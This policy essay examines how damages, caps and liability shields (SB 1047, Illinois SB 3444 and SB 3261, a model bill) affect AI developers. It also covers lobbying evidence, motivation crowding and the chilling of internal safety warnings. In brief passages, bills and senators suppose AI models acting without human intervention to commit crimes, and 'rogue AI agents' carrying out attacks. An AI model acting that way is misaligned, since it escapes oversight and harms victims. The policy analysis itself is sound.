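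The lack of insurance also changes the effect of a liability cap. Suppose a manager treats a 0.5% risk of a disaster with $100 billion in damages as zero. If she has to buy full cover priced according to the risk, three months of testing would cut her premium by $100 million, or by $15 million if a law capped damages at $15 billion. The cap could then lead her to skip the tests, even though she never thinks about the disaster. If she has no insurance, she sees no saving from the tests either way, so the cap doesn't affect her decision.

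## Does lobbying over AI liability show that developers fear it?

A company that spends money and risks goodwill to avoid a liability presumably expects that liability to cost it something. AI developers rarely mention damages when they explain their launches, but their lobbying might reveal a concern they don't mention elsewhere. In 2026 OpenAI supported a bill that would have excused developers from paying for many disasters that killed a hundred or more people. This seems to be good evidence that the company worries about such claims.

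But companies have other reasons to oppose liability bills. They may object to the audits and paperwork the same bill requires, or fear that it will encourage ordinary lawsuits. Investors and trade associations may lead the campaign on behalf of businesses that don't train frontier models.

Lobbying is also cheap. Suppose a $2 million campaign would raise the chance of a legislature passing a liability shield by five percentage points. The campaign is worthwhile if the shield is worth more than $40 million to the company. In the earlier example, the developer could lose $500 billion, and victims had a 50% chance of winning in court. A shield is worth $40 million to that company even if the chance of disaster is only about one in 6,000. Its managers could think a catastrophe very unlikely and still approve the campaign.

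### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, initially covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with expensive modified versions. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

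The liability clause let the state's attorney general sue a developer that violated the bill. If the violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could owe up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $500 million, the penalty for a first violation would be at most $50 million. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages, and the bill set no cap on these.

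The penalty rose with the cost of training, so it could in principle have affected scaling decisions. But a small chance of paying an extra 10% adds almost nothing to the expected cost of training a larger model.

The clause also changed the law less than it might seem. It gave victims no new right to sue, according to Government Technology's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*, and left existing tort law in place. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, said developers would probably be liable for such disasters anyway. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety plan and how it compared with its rivals' plans, much as courts already do in negligence cases. Opposition to the clause would therefore show only that companies disliked some additional liability to the state.

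Developers had reasons other than liability to oppose SB 1047. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a detailed safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have sought a court order enforcing that ban before anyone was hurt. A company that cared mainly about its launch dates would have had more to fear from such an order than from damages.

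### What the bill's opponents wrote

OpenAI (2024) did not mention liability in its letter opposing SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because it affects national security, and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). The omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI was unconcerned about liability, since few companies would tell a legislator that they don't want to pay damages for mass deaths.

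Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Opponents generally emphasised testing requirements and compliance costs. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice thought the companies' real worry was liability, which Gandhi called "alien to tech". But Encode Justice co-sponsored the bill, so Gandhi is not a neutral judge of its opponents' motives.

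Meta came closest to predicting that liability would change its releases. It argued that developers would publish fewer models for free download if they might have to answer for everything other people did with them. This is plausible because a developer can't recall a published model or monitor its users. But the prediction concerns how a company releases a model, not when. Meta also had a reason to exaggerate, and liability wasn't its only complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the company's objection to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

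Representative Zoe Lofgren of California went further in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), warning that companies might "simply not release models in California". Wiener pointed out that companies had made similar threats over the state's data privacy law but had not carried them out.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had money in nearly 100 AI companies, devoted part of its letter to "new civil liability". Most of that part is about the cost of audits and safety plans, the lack of agreed safety tests, and the state's power to fine developers or shut down their models. The firm also argued that existing tort law puts little liability on developers, because their contracts usually stop customers from suing over purely financial losses. That argument does not apply to people who die in an epidemic and never had a contract with the developer.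 The firm objected to criminal penalties for false statements as well, but the legislature later removed the perjury provision.

Trade associations complained about liability more openly. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, said "untenable liability risks" would stop developers from publishing large models. SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology associations, objected to "perpetually uncertain liability". NetChoice (2024), an association of online businesses, said the bill would do real harm to California's economy to prevent disasters that were "theoretical". A company that agreed would expect to pay no damages for them, so its main objection would have to be the cost of compliance. All these groups also speak for companies that don't train frontier models, so their letters are a poor guide to what frontier developers fear.

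Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). California enacted SB 53 in 2025 without a comparable liability clause. But SB 53 also dropped the annual audits and the shutdown requirement, so we can't tell from its passage which of these provisions mattered most to the companies.

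### Anthropic asked for liability after a disaster

Anthropic wanted to make liability a larger part of the bill. In July 2024, it asked legislators to remove most of the enforcement before any harm occurred and to focus instead on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" (Anthropic, 2024). Under its proposal, developers would write and publish their own safety plans, and the state would mostly check that they were honest about them. If a plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused its model.

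Anthropic compared this with a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would be right not to blame the laptop's maker, which can't realistically prevent the misuse, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse. In the virus example, this principle would make it much harder for the developer to argue that only the attacker was to blame.

Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. In an August letter, Dario Amodei told Newsom that the revised bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and he counted clearer liability among those benefits (Anthropic, 2024). He also suggested that lawmakers could make safety plans more effective by strengthening liability for catastrophes or regulating insurance.

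A company that feared catastrophic damages above all else would probably not have written these letters. But the letters don't show that Anthropic was willing to bear a large expected cost. Audits and state rules cost money immediately, while damages come only after a disaster that may never happen, so executives who ignored remote risks would also have preferred accepting liability in place of audits and state rules. Anthropic also had much less to lose in 2024 than it has now. And if it believed it was more careful than its rivals, it could expect the extra liability to burden them more. A wish to prevent disasters would explain the letters equally well.

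Anthropic's July letter also shows a weakness in its plan. The company suggested that the plan should appeal to sceptics, "who can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", though at their own peril. A manager who thinks a catastrophe is impossible would then change nothing until one happened, whereas rules that apply before a disaster don't depend on what she believes.

### A shield for catastrophes only

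Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced in February 2026, is a better test because it dealt almost entirely with catastrophes. It would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The disaster also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would probably have had no protection if a hacker closely directed a model through a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage.

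To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety plan, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results. It would lose the protection if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was merely careless. The bill listed the topics a plan had to cover but set no minimum standard of safety. A developer with a suitable plan could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

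In the virus example, a developer that had met these conditions and been careless but not reckless would pay the four thousand families nothing. Trout's proposed cap, by contrast, would come with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

The threshold could also make a safeguard expensive for the company that used it. Suppose damages are $10 million per death. A safeguard that cut deaths from 4,000 to 50 would raise a careless developer's liability from nothing to $500 million, because the shield would not cover the smaller disaster.

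Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, saying its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (PPC Land, 2026) calls the endorsement a notable shift because OpenAI had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said it would be very hard to prove that a developer had acted intentionally.

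Fear of ordinary lawsuits doesn't easily explain OpenAI's support for SB 3444, which would not have affected a suit over one suicide or a school shooting. The bill did not clearly require all 100 victims to come from a single event, so a developer might have argued that many separate deaths qualified together, but that argument seems too uncertain to be why OpenAI backed the bill. A company worried mainly about ordinary lawsuits had more reason to lobby over the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502*, which concerned product liability for AI developers and the businesses that deploy their systems.

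Dislike of compliance costs doesn't fully explain the lobbying either, because a developer that didn't want the liability shield could ignore SB 3444's conditions. Someone at OpenAI evidently thought that protection from catastrophic claims was worth some bad publicity. This is the clearest sign in the lobbying evidence that a frontier developer considers such claims.

OpenAI may still have cared more about other parts of the bill. It said it hoped state laws would inform a national framework, and SB 3444 would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping rules. A company can also support a mild bill to prevent a stricter one.

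Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and backed a stricter bill, SB 3261. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's relations with state and local governments, told Fortune that good legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

Illinois bill SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would prohibit large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. A matching House bill provided for outside audits and civil penalties.

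SB 3261 also covered smaller-scale harm. Munis reports that it would make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic has long required users of its Claude chatbot to be adults, so these provisions would probably cost it less than they would cost OpenAI. Opposing a liability shield also helps Anthropic present itself as unusually careful. Its position may be sincere, but it also fits the company's commercial interests.

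SB 3444 never reached a vote in the full state Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records three extensions of the committee deadline before the bill went back to the Assignments committee on 22 May. Illinois instead enacted a third bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. The Daily Herald describes it as mostly similar to the California and New York standards. The act also requires large developers to undergo annual outside audits, starting in 2028.

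### A bill with the opposite effect

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill also sets thresholds of 100 deaths and $1 billion of property damage, but it would make developers liable without proof of carelessness. It declares that training and releasing frontier models is an abnormally dangerous activity, which courts would probably not conclude on their own.

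Victims could demand the full amount from any frontier developer that had helped build the model, and that developer could recover a share from the others. For five years after publishing a model for download, a company would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of it. Businesses that only used or resold the model would owe nothing under the bill. This resembles channelling in nuclear law, except that victims could still sue those businesses under other laws. The bill neither caps damages nor requires insurance, so it leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

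| Bill | Main thresholds for a catastrophe | Effect on the developer's liability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage in some cases | State suits for penalties and damages if the developer broke the bill's rules | Governor's veto in September 2024 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | None owed unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly, or failed the conditions | Back to the Assignments committee in May 2026 |
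| Illinois SB 3261 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage | No shield, and a ban on unreasonable catastrophic risk | Illinois enacted a different bill |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of infrastructure | Strict liability with no cap on damages | A draft for states to copy |

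The institute's bill adds up the deaths from all of a developer's models over twelve months. If chatbots with hundreds of millions of users caused 100 separate suicides in a year, these could count as one catastrophe. A developer might therefore oppose the bill because of lawsuits like those it already faces, not because of liability for an epidemic.

### What developers asked Washington for

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that AI companies want a liability shield goes well beyond what the companies themselves have requested. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Wright 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). That waiver concerns antitrust law, not claims by injured people. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company did not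 think the waiver was currently necessary.

Three days after Amodei's essay appeared, Bessent told a House committee to be wary of exempting AI companies from liability. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," he said. The following week, Pringle reports, he said in a television interview that the government could not "absolve" the companies of responsibility. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

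Bessent's description is partly accurate, since an antitrust waiver removes one kind of liability and OpenAI had supported an actual liability shield in Illinois a few months earlier. But the dispute started with an essay by Amodei, whose company had opposed that shield. The companies may have asked for more in private, but Bessent's remarks are poor evidence that they did.

A developer could also gain protection without asking for a liability shield. States make most tort law, so a federal law that overrode state AI rules might also block victims' claims, depending on its wording. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models.

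When Stan wrote in mid-September, nobody had published the bill's text. If victims could sue over a breach of the new duty, the bill might preserve or increase developers' liability. If only a federal agency could enforce the duty, and the override covered tort claims, the bill could protect developers from liability. Even then, a company might support the bill just to avoid following 50 sets of state rules.

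Other members of Congress wanted more liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties argued that the makers and users of advanced AI should face civil and criminal liability when people misuse it. The senators thought liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents.

According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts presented a draft bill in October, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Most victims of a catastrophe would be third parties, but so is a company whose computers an AI agent breaks into. Opposition to the bill could therefore come from fear of frequent claims that developers could afford to pay, as well as from fear of catastrophic liability.

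Anthropic's draft of a federal law suggests it had a different worry. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a version Politico obtained in October. Independent evaluators would test frontier models and report serious dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. No other federal agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

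Four months earlier, a government order had led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in a single evening. Anthropic's draft would make such an order much harder to issue, and TechSpot mentions no limit on damages in its account of the draft. The draft could increase the company's liability, because victims could use an evaluator's warning as proof that a disaster was foreseeable, but a favourable evaluation would help Anthropic show that it had been careful.

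### Why a developer might want a shield but never delay

Even if OpenAI supported SB 3444 purely because it feared catastrophic claims, this would not show that the fear affects its release dates. The developer in the example should pay for a $2 million lobbying campaign if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 0.016%. If three months of testing would cost $400 million and remove 40% of that risk, liability would justify the delay only when the chance of disaster was at least 0.4%, which is 25 times as high. If the developer's estimate fell between those two figures, it would be rational to lobby for a shield and still release every model on schedule even if it didn't get one.

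The gap is wider in practice because a liability shield covers many models, while a delay makes only one safer. If the shield covered 20 models, lobbying for it would be worthwhile at a risk of only one in 125,000 per model.

A shield could still lead such a company to skip inexpensive precautions. If the risk is 0.016%, a filter that cut it by 40% would save the developer $16 million in expected damages. Without a shield, the developer would buy the filter for $10 million, but it would have no financial reason to if the shield removed all its liability. Lobbying for a shield is therefore better evidence that liability affects a developer's spending on inexpensive precautions than that it affects the pace of its launches.

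Different people may also make the decisions about lobbying and about releasing models. A company's lawyers and lobbyists can object to a liability that the managers planning a launch never discuss. Investors and lenders may want a liability shield to protect their money, whatever the managers think about the risk.

A company's actions after it fails to get a liability shield are better evidence of whether it fears liability than its request for one. The makers of the 1976 swine flu vaccine withheld it until Congress protected them. OpenAI kept releasing new models after SB 3444 stalled in May 2026, so it may have wanted the protection, but the company evidently did not treat it as a condition for release.

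## Does financial liability strengthen or weaken a developer's commitment to safety?

Many people at frontier developers say they want to be careful for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reprints a letter that 1,224 of them signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The signers warn that AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that society may need a way to gain time. Such letters are easy to sign, and Anthropic has dropped its own commitment to pause, but many of the signers presumably meant what they signed.

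Making AI developers pay for disasters could strengthen their employees' sense of duty to prevent them by showing that society takes the danger seriously, or weaken it by making safety seem like a financial question rather than a moral one. Economists call this motivation crowding. A penalty or payment "crowds in" people's own motives when it strengthens them and "crowds out" those motives when it weakens them.

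### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known experiment took place in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then began charging parents 10 shekels, just under $3, for being more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

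| Period | Late pick-ups per week at an average centre with the fine | At an average centre without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse, and that the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. The data also fit a second explanation they offer, which doesn't involve morality. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who were often late, so some may have feared that the centre would expel their child, and the fine gave them reason to believe that a small charge was the worst they would face.

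*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up at ten centres, also found that lateness increased after a fine was introduced, and that it increased most among the families who had been late most often before. If companies behave similarly, financial liability for disasters would weaken the commitment to safety most at developers that were already inclined to rush.

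Payments can crowd out motives too. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8% of 305 residents said yes, but only 24.6% did when the question included compensation. Raising the offer, to as much as $8,700 per person, made almost no difference. In another survey, of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

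Many of the Swiss residents seem to have regarded accepting the site as a civic duty until someone offered to pay them. However, they were answering a survey, not voting, and the study concerned a reward for accepting a danger, whereas liability is a penalty for causing one.

### Penalties that worked

Frey and Jegen reviewed evidence from many countries and concluded that crowding effects can sometimes outweigh the ordinary effect of a price. But *Incentive based interventions*, a review chapter that Gneezy co-wrote, cites many experiments in which people responded to incentives in the usual way. And when other researchers described a day-care centre in online surveys, respondents said a fine would make them late less often. They showed little sign of crowding out, and went back to their earlier answers once the fine ended. People may act differently at a real day-care centre, but the result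 is a reason not to treat the Haifa finding as a general law.

Unlike in Haifa, late pick-ups fell after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents for them in 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports a drop from about 159 a month to 96 at the town's 32 after-school centres. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained the trouble that lateness caused its staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort.

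Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, but evidence from one town can't show which of them mattered. Asnières also had no comparison group, and its parents were late for about 0.6% of pick-ups before the fine, compared with nearly 5% in Haifa.

The size of the incentive probably matters as well. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini gave people 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than both those offered no extra money and those paid one or three shekels. The small payment seems to have changed how people saw the task without making them try harder.

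People also respond differently to penalties. In the *Fee vs Fine* experiment, participants could take money, and a penalty for taking it led some to take more and others to stop. More people stopped when the experimenters called the penalty a fee than when they called it a fine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that market language always weakens morals.

### Lawyers or allies?

Crowding out at a developer might begin with lawyers joining the meetings where managers decide on releases. If managers mainly fear damages, they may ask whether the company could defend a release in court instead of whether the release is safe. Lawyers would then favour tests that juries understand and rivals already run, and a researcher with an unusual worry would find it harder to get managers to listen. Managers would give no weight to extinction, the danger that worries many safety researchers most,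 because it would create no liability.

But liability could also help that researcher. A manager with a launch date can dismiss a moral objection more easily than a warning that the model might bankrupt the company and that the directors could be personally liable for ignoring her memo. Legal risk can change a doubtful practice, as when Anthropic moved from pirated books to scanned ones "for legal reasons." But legal warnings don't always work. DuPont's executives overruled their own legal department about C8.

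In the earlier example, a three-month delay reduced the developer's expected liability by $500 million, or by $15 million if liability was capped at $15 billion. Suppose the managers would also give up $700 million of profit purely because they think caution is right. The table shows the most profit they would give up for the delay.

| Law | If liability adds to their sense of duty | If liability replaces it |
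|---|---|---|
| No liability | $700 million | $700 million |
| Liability without a cap | $1,200 million | $500 million |
| Liability with a $15 billion cap | $715 million | $15 million |

The cap reduces the amount managers would give up for safety by $485 million in both columns. Under the cap, managers who keep their sense of duty still accept the $400 million delay, but those who have come to see safety as a legal expense do not. Crowding out would therefore make a cap more dangerous, unless the cap also revived the old sense of duty. The day-care results suggest this is unlikely, since parents didn't become punctual again when the fine ended.

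Crowding out is probably weaker at AI developers than in Haifa. The parents paid the fine themselves, knew how much it was and used the service every week. A safety researcher pays nothing if her employer loses a lawsuit, and $200 billion for thousands of deaths doesn't look like the price of a service. In Frey's theory, the effect also depends on whether people feel that a penalty controls or supports them, and staff who already want more caution would probably see liability as support. Liability seems more likely to help safety staff than to weaken their commitment, but this is a guess from experiments on quite different people.

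### What a cap would tell managers

The less famous explanation of the day-care result may be the most useful one for a debate about liability caps. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they picked up their children late. Developers today are in a somewhat similar position, because nobody knows what would happen to a company that caused a catastrophe. It might lose everything in court, or the government might take it over. A law that limited damages to $15 billion would remove part of that uncertainty, and managers might conclude that lawmakers had decided what a catastrophe was worth.

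A cap on damages doesn't stop the government from withdrawing a model, prosecutors from bringing charges or customers from leaving, so managers would be wrong to conclude that $15 billion is the worst that could happen. If they understand this, a cap should reassure them much less than the fine reassured parents.

The rest of the law could make it clearer that a liability cap is not permission to be careless. The American nuclear cap comes with compulsory insurance and a regulator that can shut reactors down, and California's wildfire cap disappears if a company consciously disregards safety. Both laws resemble the scheme in Asnières, where parents knew that paying the fine did not entitle them to keep coming late. Illinois's SB 3444 required much less. A careless developer could have qualified for its liability shield with a safety plan that met no minimum standard, and managers could easily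 have read that as permission.

Nobody seems to have tested how managers interpret a liability cap. If the day-care pattern applies, though, a legislature should be wary of introducing a cap as an experiment, because repealing it might not restore the caution it removed.

### Warnings that become evidence

Liability can also affect what staff are willing to write down. In an American lawsuit, victims can usually demand a company's internal messages, and copying a lawyer on a safety memo does not make it confidential. In the virus example, an email that said "we should test this for another month" might be the families' best evidence.

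Google has shown how a technology company may respond to legal risk. From 2008, while expecting lawsuits and investigations, it told employees to be careful about what they wrote on sensitive subjects and set internal chats to delete automatically unless someone chose to keep them. A federal judge criticised these practices in a 2024 antitrust ruling. Although the practices concerned competition, an engineer who learns to avoid writing about one legal risk may well avoid writing about others, including safety risks.

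Medicine has the most research on this problem, because doctors often say that fear of lawsuits stops them from admitting mistakes. In 2006, a team led by Thomas Gallagher published a survey of 2,637 doctors in the United States and Canada. Almost all of them agreed that patients should hear about serious errors, but only 58% had ever told a patient about one, though some of the others may never have made one. Canadian doctors face fewer lawsuits, yet the two groups had similar attitudes toward disclosing errors and similar experience of doing so. Gallagher's team suggested that the culture of medicine might be a greater barrier than the law.

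Openness may even reduce the number of lawsuits. After the University of Michigan's hospitals adopted a policy of admitting errors and offering compensation when they were at fault, new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits and stays. There was no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. The hospitals' experience would also be a poor guide to an AI catastrophe. An apology and a fair offer may persuade an injured patient not to sue, but no developer could pay fair compensation to four thousand bereaved families out of its ordinary budget.

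These doctors were also deciding what to say after an injury. A developer most needs its staff to speak up before a disaster, when a warning can still prevent it but may also prove that the company knew about the danger.

A congressman has already used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. In August 2026 the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked the company about the Hugging Face intrusion, including "any potential negligence". OpenAI replied at the end of the month. In a follow-up, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) told Sam Altman that the response "reveals significant security errors". But Casar also criticized OpenAI for not releasing its logs, which he said made the response insufficient.

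How much a memo warning of a danger can hurt a developer depends on the form of liability. Under negligence, proof that the developer knew of a danger and did nothing could raise what it owes from nothing to everything it has. Under strict liability, the developer owes damages anyway, so the memo matters less, although it could still help victims prove causation or win punitive damages. A cap that disappears when a company is reckless has the unwanted side effect of making written evidence more damaging. For the $500 billion developer with a $15 billion cap, one email that proved recklessness could cost an additional $485 billion.

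Lawmakers can protect frank safety reporting without capping damages. A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals report errors to special safety organisations and keeps most of those reports out of court. A similar rule for AI developers would let staff report dangers more freely, though victims would lose some evidence unless they could still obtain the underlying test results and logs.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

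By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken its trust. The researchers replied a week later by publishing a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership, and the company defended its decision the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

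Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it has not said publicly what information the researchers shared.

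Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what they shared. Liability is a possible motive, because California was already looking into the intrusion and anything METR learned might end up in court. But a company with no fear of lawsuits would still want to protect its trade secrets and enforce its rules, and neither side's reported statements mention damages. OpenAI had also invited METR in, which counts against the idea that it was trying to keep evidence from plaintiffs.

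Even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely accurate, they could discourage warnings, because employees who are unsure what they are allowed to disclose may say less to outside evaluators. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that the three researchers feared a "chilling" effect on their former colleagues. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

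### How someone could measure this

No study has measured motivation crowding at AI developers. A survey experiment would be an inexpensive first step. Researchers could describe the same risky model to safety staff and managers at several companies, and randomly vary what they are told about the law. One group would read nothing about liability. Each of the other three would read one version of the law, with damages either unlimited, capped, or capped in return for insurance and inspections. Everyone would then say how long they would delay the release, whom they would consult and whether they would put their concerns in writing.

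The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If a cap reduced support for a delay as sharply as money reduced support for the Swiss waste site, about 50 people per group would usually be enough to detect it. If support fell only from 50% to 40%, each group would need nearly 400, so the four groups together would need more people than signed the employees' letter. Very few of the participants would be executives who approve releases.

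A better study would follow real decisions. Developers could let an independent researcher count internal warnings, days of testing, and launches delayed by staff objections, before and after a change in liability law. If the law applied only to companies above a certain size, slightly smaller ones could serve as a comparison. The researcher would need a guarantee that the data could not be used in court, or the study itself would give companies a reason to write less down.
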